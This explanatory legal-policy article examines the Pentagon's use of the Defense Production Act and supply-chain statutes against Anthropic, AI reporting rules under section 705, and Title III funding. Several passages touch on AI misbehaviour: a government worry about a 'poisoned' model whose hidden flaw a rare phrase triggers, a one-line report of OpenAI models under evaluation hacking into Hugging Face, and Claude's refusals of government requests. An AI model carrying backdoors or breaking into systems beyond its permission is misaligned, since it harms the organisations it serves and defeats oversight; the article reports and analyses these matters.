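A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic might counter that the DPA speeds up the production of commercial goods, whereas Anthropic's government models are custom-built software. That argument would be risky, because the more custom work the company had already done for the Pentagon, the harder it would be to refuse more.

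Anthropic has a better argument based on how the technology works. According to evidence that the government did not contest in California, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. A retrained Claude would therefore be a new product in a fairly literal sense, the kind that Baker thinks section 101 doesn't clearly cover. The major questions doctrine also supports Anthropic's argument, because it requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims vast power.

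In the nearest precedent, the FBI asked courts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in the courts' procedural powers. Rozenshtein recalls that a magistrate judge in New York refused because the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer." The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly lets it compel companies to act. But a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. Anthropic could also claim that training a model involves editorial choices and that the order would force it to express values it rejects. The courts haven't settled whether free speech law protects training decisions.

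Enforcement would also be awkward. Section 101 doesn't reach employment contracts, so engineers who objected to the work could resign. If the remaining staff did a poor job, the Pentagon would have to judge whether they had done so deliberately or because the work was hard. Anthropic has the stronger case on retraining, but not on the contractual restrictions.

### Indispensable and a risk

Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other. A DPA order would mean that the national defense needed Claude, while a supply-chain designation would mean that Claude endangered it. Rozenshtein found the two positions hard to reconcile. Judge Lin later treated the DPA threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

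In an April 8 post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if it is going to integrate them into sensitive systems. So the Pentagon would accept using Claude without restrictions or not using it at all, but not using it on Anthropic's terms. At a court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of trust and of a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

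This argument has some merit. The more an army depends on a supplier, the more damage the supplier can do by pulling out at a bad moment. An army that relies on one company will want a binding contract or another supplier, and it can pursue both without contradicting itself. Hegseth's threats make sense as two remedies for a fear that Anthropic might refuse to help.

They make much less sense as remedies for sabotage, which is what the supply-chain statutes cover. If officials thought Anthropic might secretly corrupt a model, ordering it to train a new one would have been reckless. Their later conduct doesn't suggest they feared sabotage much either. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest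 model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### The supply-chain statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier whose technology may carry hidden dangers. Congress enacted the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011, out of concern that a globalized technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit sets out the terms of section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

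| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of the agency |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology, or extract data |
| Written findings | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
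| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; in urgent cases this can come afterward |
| Reach | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts for work the supplier would do for the agency |
| Court challenge | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

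Pentagon regulations add another step to section 3252. Before the Secretary can act, senior officials must jointly recommend the exclusion, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

An exclusion applies only to work for the government. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude in a targeting system that it sells to the Pentagon, and also to draft replies to its airline customers. Either statute could end the first use but not the second. Hegseth's post of February 27, which banned contractors from all business with Anthropic, therefore went far beyond the law. The government later conceded in California that no statute supported that ban.

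Congress and the Pentagon seem to have had foreign threats in mind. The department's 2012 instructions for applying the earlier law describe the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements." According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government typically reserves the label for companies from adversary countries. The judges had few earlier cases to guide them. Whitford (2026), covering the hearing for the news service MLex, called the 2018 statute "relatively untested." Congress had passed separate bans naming the best-known foreign suppliers, Kaspersky of Russia and Huawei of China.

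Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors, won a related case shortly before the Anthropic rulings. The Pentagon had put it on a list of "Chinese military companies" under a different law. On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that officials should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond first, but it left the listing in force while the Pentagon corrected the mistake.

### The designation

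Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

The reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael had written on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's post. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that a model's behavior could "drift" as the company introduced new data. The Pentagon would then be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party." According to Michael, the risk grew during the negotiations as Anthropic insisted on its terms and then asked for what he called an approval role in operations. It grew further when the company took the argument to the press and questioned a military use of its product.

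Within days, agencies outside the Pentagon, including the Treasury and the State Department, had begun to drop Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the government's actions, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

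### The California ruling

On March 9 Anthropic sued in both courts, because each statute has its own route to judicial review. In California it challenged the section 3252 designation and the two orders posted on social media. Judge Lin suspended all three on March 26 with a preliminary injunction. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

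In her final decision on August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held first that the government had punished the company for its speech. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Judge Lin didn't believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials granted clearances and praised the product, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

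She also found that the designation didn't fit the statute. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read this as covering "covert acts or hacks." Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and a supplier doesn't become an adversary by being stubborn about a contract. The Pentagon had other ways to protect itself, including not buying Claude.

The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and his letters to Congress didn't discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted. Judge Lin held that this violated the company's right to due process, because officials had shown no urgency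 and Anthropic could easily have corrected their mistakes about its technology.

The most serious mistake was about the supposed kill switch. Michael told the court on March 17 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim, and the government's lawyers eventually said real-time access was not the department's true concern. They argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model in a future update. Judge Lin saw the change as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext.

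The poisoning argument is stronger than the kill switch argument. A model with a hidden flaw that only a rare phrase triggers could pass many tests, so a government has good reason to worry about one. But the Pentagon tests every new version of Claude before deciding whether to deploy it, and the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a flaw. It also didn't claim that its audit of the existing models had found any tampering. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the remaining basis for the argument.

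Judge Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation, as the lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) recount. She sided with the government on a few points, including Anthropic's claim that the President had violated the separation of powers. Under the judgment, the Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, defended the Pentagon, writing that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." That uncertainty is a sound reason to stop buying from a company, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed to call the company an adversary.

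### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The case in Washington concerned only the exclusion under section 4713. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, but they agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

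With the California injunction also in force, Anthropic could keep working for other agencies but not for the Pentagon. MeriTalk explained that defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

Most of the outside briefs in Washington supported Anthropic, including those from former military leaders, 149 former judges, technology trade groups, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. The court's opinion lists only one brief for the government, which Thayer filed. The imbalance made no visible difference to the majority. At the May 19 argument, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the kill switch, since the Pentagon would still be left with an unpredictable model, Axios reported. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach," according to Whitford.

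On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. The judges reasoned that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. This left the Pentagon unsure that the model would "perform as needed and intended."

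The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly notifying the company of the decision and its reasons, then giving it a fair opportunity to contest them. The 2018 act allows notice and a chance to respond to come after the decision when a national security interest is urgent.

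The two rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary," and a company can more easily "manipulate" a product than "subvert" one. Someone could therefore accept both rulings and conclude that the Pentagon picked one suitable law and one unsuitable one.

The courts did disagree about the facts and the Constitution, though. Judge Lin thought the refusals at the health agency came from using the wrong version of the product, a problem that had been solved, and that the comment about the military operation was a question that led to nothing. The D.C. Circuit treated refusals of government requests and a dispute over an operation as evidence of risk. Judge Lin thought the government had acted because Anthropic criticized it in public, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it had acted because Anthropic wouldn't sign.

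The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could work against AI security. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, which makes the public safer. If built-in restrictions count toward a supply-chain risk, the government could hold that training against any developer that sells to it. The Pentagon might never use the power that way, but a company bidding for a defense contract now has reason to wonder whether the Pentagon will treat its safeguards as a defect.

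In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association similarly objects that the judges widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

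On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. For now the September decision stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

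### The order that never came

Rozenshtein wrote in February that Hegseth only needed a DPA threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, not a win in court. By that standard the threat failed, because Anthropic refused two days later. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. They agreed before the ultimatum, so their agreement doesn't show that the DPA threat influenced them.

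The Pentagon probably had practical reasons for choosing exclusion. A DPA order needs the company's cooperation, and an unwilling developer would have immediately gone to court to test a clause that judges have barely interpreted. The Pentagon can exclude a supplier by itself, and judges defer to it considerably when it cites national security, although Judge Lin showed that this deference has limits.

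The Pentagon never issued an order, which also kept courts from deciding what section 101 means. A company can challenge an order, but it has much less to challenge when an official only mentions one in a meeting. The government therefore has no ruling against it on the DPA itself, and it can threaten the next company in the same way and use the same legal arguments.

The threat did weaken the government's position in the other litigation. Judge Lin cited it in her introduction and again in her analysis, because it is hard for the government to argue that a product is too dangerous to use soon after proposing to commandeer it. A more careful official could avoid this contradiction by choosing one position before the meeting. The episode may not deter further attempts. By November, the Pentagon had considered using the DPA to pressure Nvidia, according to press reports.

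## Can the government make AI developers report on their models?

Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the government can require AI developers to report on their models, including how they test them and how they protect the weights. It used this power on frontier developers in January 2024, whereas the Pentagon only threatened to issue its orders. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those reports a year later, but the statute hasn't changed. Officials now depend mostly on what developers agree to share.

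### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the President obtain information from "any person." Officials can require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. They don't have to be buying anything, so they can use this power on a developer that has never sold to the government as easily as on a defense contractor.

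The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act, and the President has discretion to decide what qualifies. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before requesting information, officials must define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

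If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum fine and prison term as disobeying a rated order.

An official who willfully leaks confidential answers faces those penalties too. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not disclose its information unless the President determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense."

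The power under section 705, by its own terms, lasts two years longer than the rest of the Act. But the Code also refers to the Act's sunset clause for section 705's end date, so a company could contest a request it received during those two years.

### How the government normally uses it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense. It has completed more than 60 surveys since 1986, according to a bureau document for survey recipients. According to the bureau's *Industrial Base Assessments*, the surveys ask about employment, finances, production and research, and the armed services, Congress and trade associations use the results. In 2025, the bureau's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* gave the number of respondents as 28,000 and the average response time as 11 hours.

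A typical survey began in November 2026. The Pentagon and the Bureau are asking about 500 entities why qualifying 3D-printed parts for military use is so expensive and slow, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The answers will inform purchasing policy, common standards for the armed services and investment decisions.

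Under the survey rules published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company must answer completely and on time, and it can't give totals when the survey asks for specifics. A nondisclosure agreement doesn't excuse a company from answering. The Bureau may exempt a business that is less than a year old or has no physical presence in the United States. The second exemption limits what the Bureau could learn about AI, because a foreign developer can release its model weights to Americans over the internet without opening an office in the country.

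The Bureau treats every answer as confidential and publishes only combined results. This works well when 500 manufacturers respond, but with four or five frontier developers, even an average might reveal one company's answers.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models." Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

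The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still counted, which was sensible because someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

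Developers had to tell the government about:

- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats
- who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

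The list quite closely matches the main worries about AI security, which are sabotage, theft and misuse. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote testing guidance, developers had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication.

But the order only required companies to report. A developer that kept its weights on a badly guarded server could comply by describing the server accurately. Until the NIST guidance arrived, a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no such results to report.

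Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules that would make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. Commerce would have issued those rules under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The thresholds, worked out

The order required Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to report, and it set thresholds that applied until Commerce did so. A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A cluster counted if it sat in one data center, had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

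A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about a third of the threshold, so the developer would not have to report the model. With one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, it would:

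6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The result depends on how a company counts operations. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third. Commerce later proposed counting this as two operations, as the rule of thumb does. A company that counted it as one would get 6 × 10²⁵ for the larger model and conclude that it had nothing to report.

For a cluster, suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, a realistic figure for a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. The threshold is then:

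10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

At full theoretical speed, that cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 percent of that speed the same work would take 29 days. A company with half as many chips would not have to report its cluster, but it could train a reportable model in two months.

Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models, because a smaller model trained on better data might be more dangerous than a larger one. Its advantage is that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but often can't tell what a model will be able to do until after training.

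### From one survey to quarterly reports

Commerce sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar." The survey could not enforce that bar. Companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard, and section 705 doesn't let officials block a release over answers they dislike.

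That September, the Bureau proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) points out that companies had previously had to report only after the Bureau sent a survey. Under the proposal, they would have to report without first being surveyed.

Suppose a developer planned in early April to start a large training run in August. It would have to notify the Bureau by April 15, because each notice had to cover the following six months. The Bureau would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. After that, the developer would have 14 days to complete any missing answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. Once it had no more large training runs or clusters to report, it would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it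 could stop sending notices.

The Bureau also adjusted the thresholds:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters: location | Machines in a single data center | No such condition |
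| Clusters: networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Clusters: speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, ignoring a shortcut called sparsity that raises a chip's rated speed |

Applying the threshold to training runs instead of models, as the rule did, could have created a loophole. A developer that trained a model in three stages of 5 × 10²⁵ operations might have argued that no single run crossed the threshold, although the stages totaled 1.5 × 10²⁶. The rule's definition of training was broad enough to include later fine-tuning, but the rule didn't clearly require companies to add the stages together.

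Few companies would have had to report at first. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold for models. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year altogether. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, which is 30 times the average for an ordinary survey but manageable for a company that can buy 100,000 AI chips.

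### The objection that a survey had become regulation

Critics objected that Commerce was turning its power to study companies into a power to supervise them, though they didn't dispute that it could survey an industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called the rule an abuse of Korean War-era authority that could stifle innovation and threaten proprietary information. It regards the DPA as an emergency law that the government shouldn't use in ordinary times for purposes outside defense production.

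This worry is older than AI. After signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

Bullock (2024) recounts Bush's remark in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* but thinks the rule was lawful. He concedes that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off assessments, including one of the AI industry in 1994, but the Act doesn't prohibit ongoing surveys. The Act also isn't limited to arms production, and presidents of both parties have used it for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

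The wording of section 705 supports Bullock. The section lets the government gather information "by regulation" and require "the keeping of such records," powers that would be strange if it could make only one-time inquiries. Bush's objection has also been much weaker since 2003, when Congress expressly approved industry studies and didn't limit them to emergencies.

A company could have made a better case from the conditions in section 705, starting with the requirement that the information help to administer the Act. Commerce argued that the government needed to know which models were reliable, which were safe from hackers, and whether it should support the development of others, because makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and security software were building AI into their products. This is a good reason to ask how a developer protects its weights, but a weaker one to ask whether a model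 could help a terrorist make a weapon, which has little to do with what industry can supply. Commerce replied that the answers would show whether the country needed to invest in defenses. A court would probably have accepted that, because the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security.

The Bureau's open-ended questions were harder to defend. The rule listed the same topics as the order, but the questions "may not be limited to" those topics, and a final category covered any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security." Officials are supposed to define the scope of an inquiry before they begin, and this wording barely defines it. The Bureau could have fixed the problem by issuing a set list of questions each year.

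No court considered whether the government could require these reports. Bullock thought that only a company subject to the rule could probably sue, and none seemed inclined to. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of its information. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to ask only for "standardized" information relevant to national security and to restrict how it used the answers. Neither company opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so the rule would have added little to their obligations and would have bound their competitors too.

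Bullock expected Commerce to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. Commerce had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, according to the U.S. Code.

The Bureau can still collect reports, although the revocation of Biden's order means it is no longer instructed to. It had relied on section 705 and President Obama's 2012 delegation order, neither of which depends on Biden's order. The Bureau could send frontier developers another survey without waiting for Congress or a new executive order.

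### What the government learns now

The current arrangement is officially voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before giving them to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It also calls for a classified test of cyber capabilities to determine which models the process covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days isn't long enough to find the risks.

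In earlier voluntary agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't include every frontier developer. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

But a company may not feel free to refuse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, has vowed to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models,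 so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

The public may also be learning less about AI models than before. In June, the administration reportedly told the Commerce-affiliated body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

Even for the companies, a compulsory survey has some advantages over informal pressure. They would know the questions and the deadline, officials who leaked their answers would face legal penalties, and the companies could contest a subpoena in court. A company has none of these protections when an official hints at export controls in a private conversation.

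### What a new request could add

The government can learn what a model can do by testing it, but not how well the company guards it. A section 705 survey could ask each frontier developer how many people can copy the weights, which contractors have access, what thefts or attempted thefts it has detected in the past year, and how it checks training data for tampering. Even skilled testers would learn few of these answers from a 30-day test.

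A survey could also cover models that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face were still under evaluation, and a review shortly before release may come too late in such cases. If developers had to report their plans six months ahead, as in the 2024 proposal, officials would at least know which training runs to ask about.

Some groups wanted Commerce to go further in 2024. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommended fuller reports on red-team tests and safety practices, a registry of large collections of chips, and a confidential way for workers at AI companies to report concerns. Section 705 partly suits the last idea because it applies to individuals as well as companies. If the Bureau sent questions to an engineer, a nondisclosure agreement would not excuse the engineer from answering,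 and section 707 should protect against a claim for breaking the agreement. But the section does not expressly protect the engineer from losing their job, and an engineer who volunteers information is in a weaker position than one who answers a request.

The power to inspect premises may be the most useful part of section 705 for protecting model weights, but neither the order nor the proposed rule provided for inspections. A company can honestly describe a security policy that its staff ignore. An inspector who visits the data center and checks the access logs is more likely to notice that they ignore it.

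The ban on duplication would apply to any new request. If the government's evaluators already hold a developer's test results under an agreement, the Bureau can't demand them again unless those results are inadequate. This is another reason to focus on security practices, which current agreements seem to cover less thoroughly than capabilities.

The confidentiality rule could also delay security warnings. Suppose the survey revealed that three developers used the same vulnerable software to store their weights. The Bureau could tell those three, but it would need a determination that secrecy was contrary to the national defense before it could publish their answers to warn everyone else. That should be possible in a serious case, but it would take time, and the flaw would remain open in the meantime.

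The government would also have to protect what it collected. A file describing where every frontier developer keeps its weights, and how it guards them, would be very helpful to a thief. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" in 2024 and asked the public how to store it, but its proposal had companies send their quarterly notices by email. Companies would need a much safer way to send the detailed answers, and it might be better for the Bureau to leave the most dangerous details at the company and inspect them there.

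Section 705 would not let the Bureau order developers to fix the weaknesses it found, but their answers could support action under other parts of the Act. For example, if several developers reported that they couldn't get enough secure hardware from American suppliers, officials would have evidence of a shortage. They need that evidence before they can pay companies to make more of the hardware under Title III.

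## Can the government pay for more secure AI infrastructure?

Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the government can help pay for secure AI hardware if American industry won't otherwise supply enough of it in time. It can also attach security conditions to the money. But Congress designed Title III to increase production, while much of AI security depends on how carefully a company protects what it already has.

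### Guarantees, loans and purchases

The funding powers are in sections 301, 302 and 303 of the Defense Production Act. Under section 301, the government can guarantee to repay part of a private lender's loan if the borrower can't. Under section 302, it can make the loan itself. Section 303 lets the government buy a product, or commit to buying one before a company has invested in making it. The government can also pay to develop production capabilities and install its own equipment in private factories.

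| | Loan guarantee (section 301) | Loan (section 302) | Purchase or commitment (section 303) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main findings | The activity supports something essential to national defense; the borrower can't get credit on reasonable terms; a guarantee is the most cost-effective option; repayment is reasonably likely | Private financing must be unavailable on reasonable terms; in a national emergency, the President must also make findings on need, timing, cost and repayment | The product is essential to national defense; industry can't reasonably be expected to provide it in time; the purchase is the most cost-effective option |
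| Above $50 million for one shortage | Notify two committees of Congress and wait 30 days | The same | The same, and obtain an Act of Congress |

The President must make the section 303 findings in writing, in what officials call a presidential determination, and can't delegate this, though agency heads can make the findings for loans and guarantees. Defense officials said it takes six to 12 months to get a presidential determination, according to *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

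Section 303 also allows subsidies, but only for domestically produced materials. The government can use them to keep a high-cost source of a raw material in business, or to offset a temporary rise in transport costs. A copper mine might qualify, but a data center wouldn't.

The President can waive the section 303 findings and the $50 million limit during a declared national emergency, or after determining that a shortage would "severely impair national defense capability." The U.S. Code does not require the emergency to be related to the shortage, so the President has wide discretion over whether the limit applies. The Congressional Research Service finds that presidents have used the waiver fairly regularly. President Biden used it for supply chains in February 2023, and President Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026.

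Congress pays for much of this through the Defense Production Act Fund, an account at the Treasury. The money normally stays available until agencies spend it, but the U.S. Code caps the balance at $750 million at the end of each fiscal year. The cap doesn't count money that Congress added during the year or that officials have already committed, and any excess returns to the Treasury's general fund. The Secretary of Defense manages the Fund's accounts but doesn't necessarily decide how other agencies use it.

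Congress appropriated about $952 million to the Fund for fiscal years 2010 to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion for 2020 to 2025, according to *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a 2025 study by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027.

### What the money has bought

GAO found that agencies made 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion from fiscal year 2018 to 2024. Electronics received $388 million, or 12 percent. The government made only one loan in that time, lending $410 million to a maker of vaccines and medicines.

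The spending closest to AI security came in 2023, when the Pentagon funded American production of printed circuit boards and related microelectronics. According to the Hudson Institute, it wanted to rely less on foreign hardware that could contain hidden vulnerabilities or backdoors. The circuit boards in an AI data center's servers could carry the same risk.

The Pentagon has also paid for minerals that chipmakers use, as its top weapons buyer, Michael Duffey, told Congress (Defense One, *The Pentagon’s investment deals draw congressional scrutiny*, 2026). In 2026 the Energy Department began spending a $1 billion appropriation on power plants, transmission lines and pipelines, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

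| Date | Purpose | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Circuit boards and related microelectronics, three companies | About $96 million | Hudson Institute |
| September 2025 | Gallium and scandium | $29.9 million | Defense One |
| Late 2025 | Germanium | $36.6 million | Defense One |
| June 2026 | Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million | Roll Call |
| October 2026 | Transmission in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million | Roll Call |
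| October 2026 | Natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | Roll Call |

More electricity helps a data center run, but it doesn't make the data center any harder to rob.

### Buying part of a supplier

In July 2025, MP Materials, an American company that mines rare earth elements, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The purchase was expected to make the Pentagon its largest shareholder. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company's securities filings cite section 303 as the legal basis. If section 303 does allow such purchases, the government could also use it to buy part of a chipmaker or an AI developer.

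Section 303 does not mention shares. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Jack Reed called the legal basis for acquiring them questionable, because the Act authorizes purchases of industrial resources for government use and does not mention equity. He added that the White House budget office had since asked Congress for explicit authority, which suggested that the administration had doubts too.

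The request is weak evidence, since a cautious lawyer might ask for clearer authority even with a good case under existing law. Reed's argument from the Act's text is stronger. The Act defines industrial resources as materials, services, processes and manufacturing equipment, and a share in a company is none of these.

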